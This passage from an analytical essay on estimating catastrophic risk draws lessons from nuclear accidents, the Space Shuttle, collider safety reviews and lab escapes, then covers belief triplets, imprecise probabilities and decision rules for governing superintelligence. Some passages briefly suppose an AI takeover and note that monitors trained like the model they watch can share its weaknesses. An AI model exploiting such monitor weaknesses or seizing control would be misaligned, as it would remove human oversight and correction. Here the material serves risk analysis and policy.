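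Severe accidents have since destroyed one reactor core at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, bringing the total to five in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of five or more would have been about 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima by flooding the backup power supplies. If those count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 8%.

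Rasmussen's team had also studied only two American reactors, and neither resembled the one at Chernobyl. American commercial plants have had one meltdown in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of that happening was about one in five. So the predicted rate was probably too low, but by a factor of perhaps five rather than thousands. Fukushima supports the Lewis group's complaint about common causes, because a calculation that treated the three reactors as independent would have put the chance of three meltdowns in one week close to zero.

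### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers did much worse. After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA staff how likely a Shuttle flight was to end in disaster. Managers said about one in 100,000, and working engineers said about one in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

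The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been 39% at the failure rate the engineers estimated and about one in a million at the rate the managers estimated. Even the engineers were optimistic about the early flights, for which NASA later put the risk at roughly one in ten.

The 24 shuttle flights before the *Challenger* accident could not have settled whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk. All 24 had returned safely, which was almost certain under the managers' estimate and 79% likely under the engineers'. The engineers also had the history of other rockets. A range safety officer told Feynman that 121 of about 2,900 launches had failed, or one in 24. The managers replied that a rocket carrying people was bound to be much more reliable, treating their intention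 to be careful as evidence that it would be.

NASA officials also misread warning signs from earlier Space Shuttle flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case through a third of a seal's radius. Because that seal had held, officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected any erosion, so the damage was evidence that they did not understand the seal. A seal failure later destroyed *Challenger*. Managers similarly grew used to foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the Shuttle, until a piece made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing and the orbiter was lost.

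*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that *Challenger* and AI differ only in degree, because in both cases experts lacked large statistical trials and had to work from contested, imprecise judgements. This understates the difference, because the Shuttle's engineers had thousands of launches to compare with, while AI experts have no existing superintelligence to study.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared it would make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A dangerous strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it consumed the Earth.

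Brookhaven asked a group of physicists to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found that a disaster would require four conditions to hold at once: strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small pieces of it must last long enough to grow, the collider must be able to make such pieces, and the pieces must carry a negative charge. Theory counted against each condition. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, physicists quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), went through a similar chain of conditions and called one of them "exceedingly unlikely".

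Jaffe and colleagues also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, causing about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. Since the Moon is still there, dangerous strangelets must be very rare or impossible. Another group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, argued that strangelets made in space would end up in new stars and blow them up, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see also limits the risk. The table gives some of these limits and the result of multiplying each by the six billion people then alive, as Kent did for two of them.

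| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, if the Earth's destruction is very slow | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the true risk could be zero. But Kent argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The CERN group nevertheless called its main bound "safe and stringent" and said it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the bound, those 50 million ten-year runs would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The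 first version of Jaffe and colleagues' paper described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this after Kent objected, but he understands that the American government had already approved the experiment, partly because of that version.

Jaffe and colleagues could fairly answer that their case rested mainly on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, accepts that the flaws he found in the bounds don't affect the theoretical arguments. RHIC began its collisions in 2000 and no catastrophe followed, but that was the likely result under every bound in the table, so it doesn't show which of them was sound. The physicists were probably right that the collider was safe but overestimated how strongly their numbers supported that conclusion.

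### When the argument is wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated risk is very small. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument about its risk is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its own argument holds. In their example this is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. The argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000. So

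P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Making the calculated risk smaller would hardly reduce the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw stay the same, the total is still about one in a million.

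Serious flaws in scientific papers are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted. The CERN group's argument about strangelets took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. RHIC had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored the fact that only survivors can observe a planet's history. They corrected for this and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. But the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of four to eight megatons in 1954 and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

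The hardest number to defend is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. An argument for safety can be wrong without the danger being any greater. Jaffe and colleagues point out, for example, that the assumptions that would defeat the cosmic-ray bounds on strangelets would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. If the risk after a failed argument is still one in a billion, the total stays at one in a billion. People who treat ignorance as a reason for a high number can be wrong by as much as people who trust a calculation too far. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, when geologists would say about one in 14,000.

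Ord and colleagues admit that few people have any idea what this probability should be, but reply that anyone who assumes a tiny value should give a reason for it. A second, independent argument can provide that reason. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were false, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The black holes would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed.

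The formula has little effect on forecasts of AI catastrophe between about 1% and 50%, since a one in 1,000 chance of error barely changes a figure like 10%. It matters more for extreme claims in either direction. If someone is 99% sure of doom, but there is a 20% chance that her argument is flawed and the risk would then be only 10%, her estimate should be 81%. If a developer one day claims that the risk of takeover is one in a billion, that claim will be much harder to defend, because even a small chance of a flaw in the argument would make the figure irrelevant.

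### Laboratory escapes

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Other scientists asked how likely such a virus was to escape and start a pandemic.

In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory-year of such research carried a 0.01% to 0.1% risk of starting a pandemic. They used the record of American high-containment laboratories, where workers had caught four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year, and a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 that this record didn't apply to his laboratory, which had special equipment, vaccinated its staff, and kept antiviral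 drugs and quarantine rooms ready. He adjusted the risk for these precautions and estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years, which is more than three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

Part of the gap comes from multiplying many uncertain factors, as in Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk. Precautions can also fail together. A worker who doesn't notice that she has been exposed will neither take the drugs nor go into quarantine, so multiplying the benefits of both overstates how well they protect her. In an example titotal gives from politics, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, who went on to win, a 2% chance of the Republican nomination in 2015 by treating it as six separate hurdles with a 50% chance at each.

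Nobody can yet tell which estimate is right. No one has reported a pandemic from the altered bird flu, but SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Many virologists think the 1977 flu pandemic came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because the virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. Gryphon Scientific, which carried out a full assessment for the American government, mostly compared the risks of different experiments because it had too little data on human error to estimate absolute risks.

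Fouchier's figure is much less believable than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The chance that he misjudged how his safeguards work must be far greater than one in 33 billion, and under Ord and colleagues' formula that chance largely determines the result. Lipsitch and Inglesby may have overstated the risk for an unusually careful laboratory, but even if their estimate were a hundred times too high, it would still be much closer to the truth than Fouchier's, which implies a wait longer than the age of the universe for an accident.

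### What carries over to superintelligence

Analysts leave out paths to disaster in almost every field. Challenger's seals, Columbia's foam and Castle Bravo's lithium-7 were physical causes that experts had missed or dismissed. An AI system can also search for paths that nobody has thought of. Common-cause failures apply to AI too, since monitors that come from the same training as the model they watch can share its weaknesses.

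The Shuttle is the clearest example of institutional optimism, because NASA's managers estimated the risk of failure to be a thousand times lower than its engineers did. AI companies likewise estimate the risks of products they want to sell. But their engineers may be no better at this than their managers, because they have no record comparable to the rocket failures that NASA's engineers could learn from.

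Much of what made the better calculations work is missing for AI. Konopinski and his co-authors could use known laws of physics to compare the energy that burning air would gain and lose, but no similar law limits what a superintelligence could do. Reactors and Shuttles also operated many times, so their records eventually contradicted the wrong figures. People could learn from those accidents because the damage was limited. The *Challenger* accident killed seven people, and NASA redesigned the seals and flew again. If a superintelligence takes over, nobody may be able to correct the estimate.

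Plenty of data on smaller harms might not be enough to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. In a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, the chance of an attack fell in a regular way as the number of deaths rose. titotal extends this trend to the whole human race and gets a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. But a slight bend in the trend line would make that chance a thousand times lower, and the recorded attacks are seven orders of magnitude smaller than extinction. Extrapolating from a complete list of today's AI accidents would raise the same problem.

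### Guarantees and probabilities in five industries

Touzet and colleagues compare five industries and find that all of them combine probabilities with pass-or-fail requirements that apply however unlikely an accident is.

| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a set list of accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, under pessimistic assumptions | Estimates of core damage, radioactive release and harm to the public |
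| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known weaknesses by severity, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Estimates of expected losses in money, especially for insurance |
| Finance | Banks must survive an imagined severe recession | Estimates of losses on the worst days |
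| Submarines | The US Navy certifies a hull only on evidence that inspectors can verify | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The cybersecurity row fits their claim poorly, since a severity score is not a guarantee. The other rows show why fixed requirements appeal to people who distrust probability estimates. An airline passenger doesn't need to know how often engines fail during take-off if the aircraft can still climb after losing one. But each requirement covers only the accident it specifies. Fukushima's operators had prepared for a tsunami of about six metres, and the one that reached the plant was more than twice as high.

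Touzet and colleagues think that some AI risks are severe enough to demand guarantees of this kind, but that developers cannot give them for today's models. Engineers design a reactor from parts whose behaviour they understand, whereas developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they can't tell from those numbers why it acts as it does. A model can do so many things that nobody can list every credible accident it should be designed to withstand. It may also find ways around a rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on AI that people can prove is safe.

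Some argue that the probability of the worst harms must be zero, but no proof can establish that. Ord and colleagues consider reports that call a catastrophe impossible. Such a report sets P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, at zero. The overall probability, P(X), stays above zero as long as the argument might be flawed and a flaw would leave some risk. A proof about an AI system would depend on a correct description of the system, its surroundings and the harm to be prevented. It could still be very useful, because a narrow guarantee is easier to check than a forecast of what a superintelligence will want. For example, a proof might show that no software command can override a physical power switch, though someone would still have to be willing to use the switch.

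## Stating ignorance without a single probability

NASA's engineers could base their 1% estimate of a Shuttle failure on thousands of rocket launches, but a forecaster who gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe has no such record. An official who sees only "1%" can't tell the two estimates apart, though she might have good reason to treat them differently. Some analysts therefore want experts to state both how likely they think an event is and how much they don't know.

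### The half-seen die

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star on the whole die, so your evidence for rolling a star amounts to 1/6. If all three unseen sides had stars, the chance would be 4/6, and you have no evidence against that. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

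In a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, the 1/6 is the Belief in a star and the 4/6 is its Plausibility. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is the total weight minus the evidence against it. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance, and it disappears once you look at the other three sides. If exactly one of those sides has a star, Belief, Plausibility and the probability are all 2/6.

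An expert can describe her view of a catastrophe in the same way, with three numbers that add up to one: her certainty that it will happen (*C*), her certainty that it won't (*N*), and her ignorance (*I*). Her Belief in catastrophe is *C* and its Plausibility is *C* + *I*. For a star on the die, the triplet (*C*, *N*, *I*) is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6).

The degrees of support for and against a claim need not add up to one. Lohn imagines a witness, reliable 80% of the time, who accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8, but the other 0.2 does not support his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. The triplet for his guilt (support for, support against, unknown) is (0.8, 0, 0.2).

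### What a forecast of 25% could mean

The concerned forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 discussion began with a median probability of existential catastrophe of 25%. Lohn's method converts a triplet to a single probability by dividing *C* by *C* + *N*, so 25% could represent either (0.25, 0.75, 0) or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). A forecaster with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant, so that only chance remains, and considers catastrophe fairly implausible. A forecaster with the second has almost no evidence either way, so her Belief in catastrophe is only 0.001 but its Plausibility is 0.997.

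The sceptics' median was 0.1%, or 250 times lower. Yet both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe:

| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, as *C*/(*C* + *N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 25% |

With these triplets, the groups would agree about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence for safety. More argument about how an AI might seize power would then do little to bring them together, and they would do better to examine the sceptics' reasons for thinking that it couldn't. The groups were never asked for triplets, and Lohn doesn't claim that they held these views. Their stated arguments suggest to him that they differed in Belief too.

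### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. An official who wants to combine their views must first find out what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

If they mean ignorance, the triplets are (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). The combined evidence fails to support catastrophe only where both experts are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. Neither expert has any evidence of safety, so the Plausibility is 1.

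If they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). Multiplying each of A's figures by each of B's gives four products:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards it and divides the rest by 0.71 so that the total is one again. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and the Plausibility is also 0.042 because no ignorance remains. Under Ronald Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance. The triplet is (0.03, 0.68, 0.29), with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

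The official should respond differently to each of these results. If Belief is 0.32 and Plausibility is 1, she has some reason to fear a catastrophe and none to feel safe, so she might ask developers for evidence of safety before they go further. If both are 0.042, the experts claim that there is nothing left to learn, and she only has to decide whether a 4% risk is acceptable. If Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32, she should find out why the experts disagree, because their disagreement accounts for the whole gap.

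Dempster's rule makes sense if both sources are sound and only one answer can be true, since the contradictory combinations cannot have occurred. But it can go badly wrong when a source is mistaken. In an example from Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that he has concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of only 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which better describes two doctors who contradict each other.

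The choice of rule matters less when the experts admit to a lot of ignorance. Lohn also treats each expert as only 30% reliable, which turns their triplets into (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) and (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). Both rules then give a Belief of about 0.08 and a Plausibility of just under 0.6. But if the experts have read the same papers, multiplying their figures counts the same evidence twice. He then recommends logarithmic pooling, which is close to taking a geometric mean of their figures and gives a Belief of 0.05 and a Plausibility of 0.75.

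Dempster's 0.042 is lower than either expert's own figure. It also depends on an easily missed assumption, because Bayes' rule gives the same result only if both experts started at 50%. An expert who came down from 50% to 15% must have seen evidence of safety, and two such experts should be more reassuring than one. But if both started at 1% and independent evidence moved them up to 15% and 20%, each has seen strong evidence of danger, and Bayes' rule puts the combined probability at 81%. An official who hears "15%" and "20%" should therefore ask what probability each expert gave before seeing the evidence.

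### Turning a triplet into a probability

Dividing *C* by *C* + *N* ignores *I*, which amounts to assuming that what the expert doesn't know resembles what she does. That is reasonable for a die if the unseen sides are probably like the others, but much less so when the known part is 0.4% of the total, as in (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). Here the division gives 25%, while splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. Lohn says in a footnote that, to a Bayesian, ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, which fits an answer near 50% better than 25%.

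Splitting the ignorance also removes most of the disagreement between the two groups of forecasters. The sceptics' triplet gives 25% and the concerned group's gives 50%, so a 250-fold gap shrinks to a twofold one, although neither group has learned anything new about AI. The division does even worse with one-sided evidence. It gives 100% for (0.15, 0, 0.85), although the expert is mostly ignorant. Any formula for converting a triplet into one probability requires the analyst to decide what the missing evidence would have shown.

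Triplets are also hard to obtain, because to state her ignorance as a number, an expert must know what fraction of the relevant information she has. That is hard to judge if some dangers have not occurred to anyone. A figure like 0.996 is as falsely precise as the probability it replaces. Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He defends them mainly as a better way to think and communicate about risk.

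### Sets of probabilities

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley instead represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise view that the evidence allows. For the die, their probabilities of rolling a star could range from 1/6, if no unseen side has one, to 4/6, if all three do. These limits are the same as the Belief and Plausibility given earlier. The two methods don't always match, and Lohn warns against treating Belief and Plausibility as limits on the probability once an analyst has combined the opinions of experts who disagree.

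When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule. The two ministries that moved from 0.1% to 0.3% and from 10% to 25% on the same evidence could both sit on one such committee. Its range would move with their estimates, and nobody would have to decide which ministry's starting estimate was right.

However, a committee can't learn if its initial probabilities cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. They will still cover that range after any amount of ordinary evidence, because some starting probability leads to each final one. Walley replied that complete ignorance is a trivial state, and that people who start close to it can still learn. If the range is 1% to 99%, for example, evidence 99 times as likely under catastrophe raises the lower end to 50%. But if the lower end had been 0.01%, the same evidence would raise it only to about 1%. Somebody still has to choose the limits, and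 the choice matters because the data are so scarce.

A forecaster can give one probability and say how far new evidence would move it, and a Bayesian might say that this makes ranges unnecessary. An official should ask for this information. It distinguishes a fair coin from one with an unknown bias, because a toss changes the probability of heads only for the second. But it doesn't explain why anyone would rather bet on the fair coin, since both probabilities start at 50%. Joyce and others think that this preference can be reasonable, and that a range of probabilities explains why.

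### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a range. Suppose your probability that it will rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80%, and you care only about money. Someone tells you that she will offer you two bets, one straight after the other:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected value across your range |
|---|---|---|---|
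| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | from −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | from −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | $5 |

Your committee is divided on each bet, so refusing A seems reasonable, and so does refusing B. But by refusing both, you give up the $5 that the two bets together guarantee. Someone with a single probability would take at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking at any probability of rain below 60%, and B at any probability above 40%.

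Elga considers several repairs. You could bet as if your probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range, but then you might as well have a single probability. You could also resolve to accept B if you refuse A. Elga objects that refusing A doesn't change what you could win or lose on B, so if you care only about money, he sees no reason why your earlier refusal should matter.

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* shows that one cautious rule avoids the objection. Under this rule, you judge each option by its lowest expected value across the committee and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. You also take into account what you will choose later. If you accept A, you will accept B, because both bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If you refuse A, you will refuse B, because B alone has a lowest expected value of −$7.50.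 So the first choice is between $5 and nothing, and you accept A. Chandler's proof assumes that you expect to choose rationally later, to remember what you did, and not to change your mind about the rain. He also shows that several more permissive rules allow people to refuse both bets.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the cautious rule survives, but pointed out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose you can win $15 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $10 if it lands tails, so the bet is worth $2.50. The coin's two sides are painted over, and a friend has written a sentence on one and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. You know nothing about whether the sentence is true. If you see which sentence landed face up before you bet, your probability of heads becomes your probability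 that this sentence is true, so it spreads from 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%. The lowest expected value of the bet is now −$10, so under the cautious rule you refuse it. Foreseeing this, you would pay up to $2.50 not to look. This makes the rule unattractive for a government that is supposed to be gathering evidence about AI.

Other replies reject Elga's standard. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that his assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. But *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) argues against several replies to Elga on the grounds that such people would bet unpredictably. Elga's argument is about perfectly rational individuals, so it doesn't rule out using a range to record disagreement among a government's experts. But it identifies a mistake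 that governments could easily make. Suppose one programme gains 15 if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous and loses 10 if it doesn't, while another gains 15 if AI is safe and loses 10 if it isn't. Ministers should consider such programmes together, because two ministries that judge them separately might reject both and miss a certain gain of 5.

### Deciding with a range

If catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, building superintelligence is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. An official who puts the risk between 2% and 20% can therefore reject the project, and one who puts it between 0.01% and 0.5% can accept it, without settling on a single number. If her range is 0.1% to 10%, it includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't settle the question. She can still see which research might settle it, since she needs evidence strong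 enough to raise the lower end of the range above 1% or bring the upper end below it. If she has to decide before that evidence arrives, she can't do so from the range alone.

Lohn recommends that officials keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would show when a forecaster's 25% rests on almost no evidence. His suggestion that high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy is weaker, because Plausibility is high for almost any disaster that nobody has studied. An official who acted on Plausibility alone would forbid most new technologies, while one who acted on Belief alone would permit nearly all of them, even if one of them would kill everyone.

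## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

When different probabilities within an official's range would lead her to different decisions, she needs another rule for choosing. Decision theorists have proposed several, and these can lead to different choices even in a problem with only three options and two possible outcomes.

### Three rules and an invented table

Suppose a government can let developers build a new technology at full speed, make them go slowly, or halt the work. The technology will prove either safe or dangerous. In these invented payoffs, zero represents the world as it is now.

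| Policy | If safe | If dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slow | 70 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the chance of danger is *p*, the expected value is 100 − 1,100*p* for full speed, 70 − 130*p* for slow and zero for halt. Full speed is best when *p* is below 3.1%, slow when it is between 3.1% and 53.8%, and halt when it is higher. Two ministers who put the danger at 5% and 50% would both go slowly, so they would not need to agree on the probability. But a minister who put it at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI, would go at full speed, and one who believed Yampolskiy's 99% would halt.

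The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. A government that follows it halts, and needs no probabilities to decide. Because only the worst results matter under this rule, the government would still halt if a safe technology were worth a million instead of 100.

Minimax regret takes account of missed benefits. Regret is the difference between an option's value and that of the best option in the same circumstances. If the technology proves safe, a government that halted regrets the 100 it gave up. If it proves dangerous, a government that went slowly regrets the 60 it lost. Going slowly has the smallest maximum regret, so a government following this rule would choose it. Leonard Savage suggested the rule in 1951, three years before he published his case for expected utility.

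The result depends heavily on the assumption that going slowly prevents 94% of the loss from a dangerous technology. If it prevented only half, the largest regret from going slowly would be 500, and the government would halt instead.

The rule also has an odd flaw. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, to halt and spend heavily on safety research, which yields −20 if the technology is safe and 50 if it is dangerous. Each policy's largest regret is now 1,050 for full speed, 110 for slow, 100 for halt and 120 for the new policy. Halt has the smallest, so the government switches from slow to halt because of a proposal it rejects.

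### Adding a rival

A rival country might also build the technology whatever this government does. In that case, full speed scores −300, slow −400, and halt −900, because a country that has halted has no say in how the rival builds the technology and little defence if the rival misuses it. The worst result of halting is now −900, compared with −400 for going slowly, so a government using maximin switches from halt to slow. A government using minimax regret still chooses slow, with a largest regret of 100.

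How cautious a government is under maximin depends on which possibilities it lists. A lobbyist could add a pandemic that only the new technology could stop, in which full speed scores zero, slow −1,500 and halt −2,000. Full speed would then have the least bad worst case, so maximin would favour it. The government can't object that such a pandemic is unlikely, because maximin ignores probability. To keep far-fetched cases off the list, the government needs at least a rough estimate of how probable they are.

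### Weighing the best case against the worst

American agencies assess the costs and benefits of major rules under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Under the 2003 version, an agency that can't quantify the probabilities should present a range of plausible scenarios. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) criticizes the circular for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or use the results. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, but the Trump administration ordered the 2003 version reinstated in 2025, so the criticism applies again.

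Farber recommends α-maxmin, among other methods. An official identifies the best and worst plausible outcomes of each option and chooses α, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the more pessimistic she wants to be. She scores each option as α times its worst outcome plus (1 − α) times its best. In the table without a rival, if α is one half, full speed scores −450, slow scores 5 and halt scores 0, so she goes slowly.

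With only two outcomes, this method uses the same arithmetic as expected value, with α in place of *p*, so her choice changes at the same 3.1% and 53.8%. A Bayesian could fairly say that α is a probability under another name. The two methods differ once the rival is included as a possible outcome, because the worst case for full speed is a dangerous technology, while for halting it is the rival. Farber likes the α method partly because it puts the value judgement in front of elected officials instead of hiding it in a technical model. That is an advantage, but a minister who can't defend a 3% probability against a 4% one will find her choice of α no easier to defend.

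Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, would keep ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Like Savage's followers, he holds that every choice implies some probability, so he considers deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking. Yet he too distrusts analyses that rest on tiny chances of enormous losses, and wants agencies to justify decisions based on them in words as well as numbers. He also proposes that agencies report annually on the catastrophic risks in their field. In practice, he and Farber would both have an agency publish its scenarios and reasons. They differ mainly over whether it should also publish a single expected value.

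### The dismal theorem

In the table, the loss from a dangerous technology is 1,000. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered the case where nobody can say how large the worst loss might be. Under his "dismal theorem", the amount society should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit, and standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

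The theorem assumes that the analyst does not know how widely outcomes vary. If she knows the spread of a bell curve, the chance of a result six standard deviations below the average is about one in a billion. If she has to estimate the spread from ten observations, she must allow for the true spread being wider than it looks, and the chance rises to about one in 15,000. The resulting distribution has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme events falls only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman also assumes that each further loss hurts more as people approach destitution, so with fat tails the harm from extreme events eventually grows faster than their probability falls.

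Expected loss can depend heavily on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose a loss of 1,000 has a 1% chance, and each loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely. The contributions to the expected loss are 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, which add up to about 11. If each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely, the contributions are 10, 20, 40 and so on, and the total grows without limit. An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming a maximum possible loss, but the answer then depends on the maximum chosen. A maximum of a billion gives an expected loss of 1,270, and a maximum of a million billion gives 81,910.

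Weitzman expected people to object to the infinity, and replied that removing it leaves a number that depends on an arbitrary cap. He sets his own cap by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If they value a life at 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. If they value the survival of civilisation ten times as highly, it is about 0.1%. A proper analysis would then have to include disasters that destroy 99% or 99.9% of consumption, which no climate model did when he wrote.

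Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A draft from the year before, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), explains that the harm must become infinite as consumption approaches zero and that the tail must also be fat enough; both conditions are necessary. In his simplified version, the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to *c*ᵏ and utility is −*c*^(1−α), where *c* is consumption and α measures risk aversion, so a higher α means that people dread poverty more. Expected utility is finite only if *k* is greater than α − 2. For example, it is finite if α is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, but not if α is 3.5 and *k* is 1.

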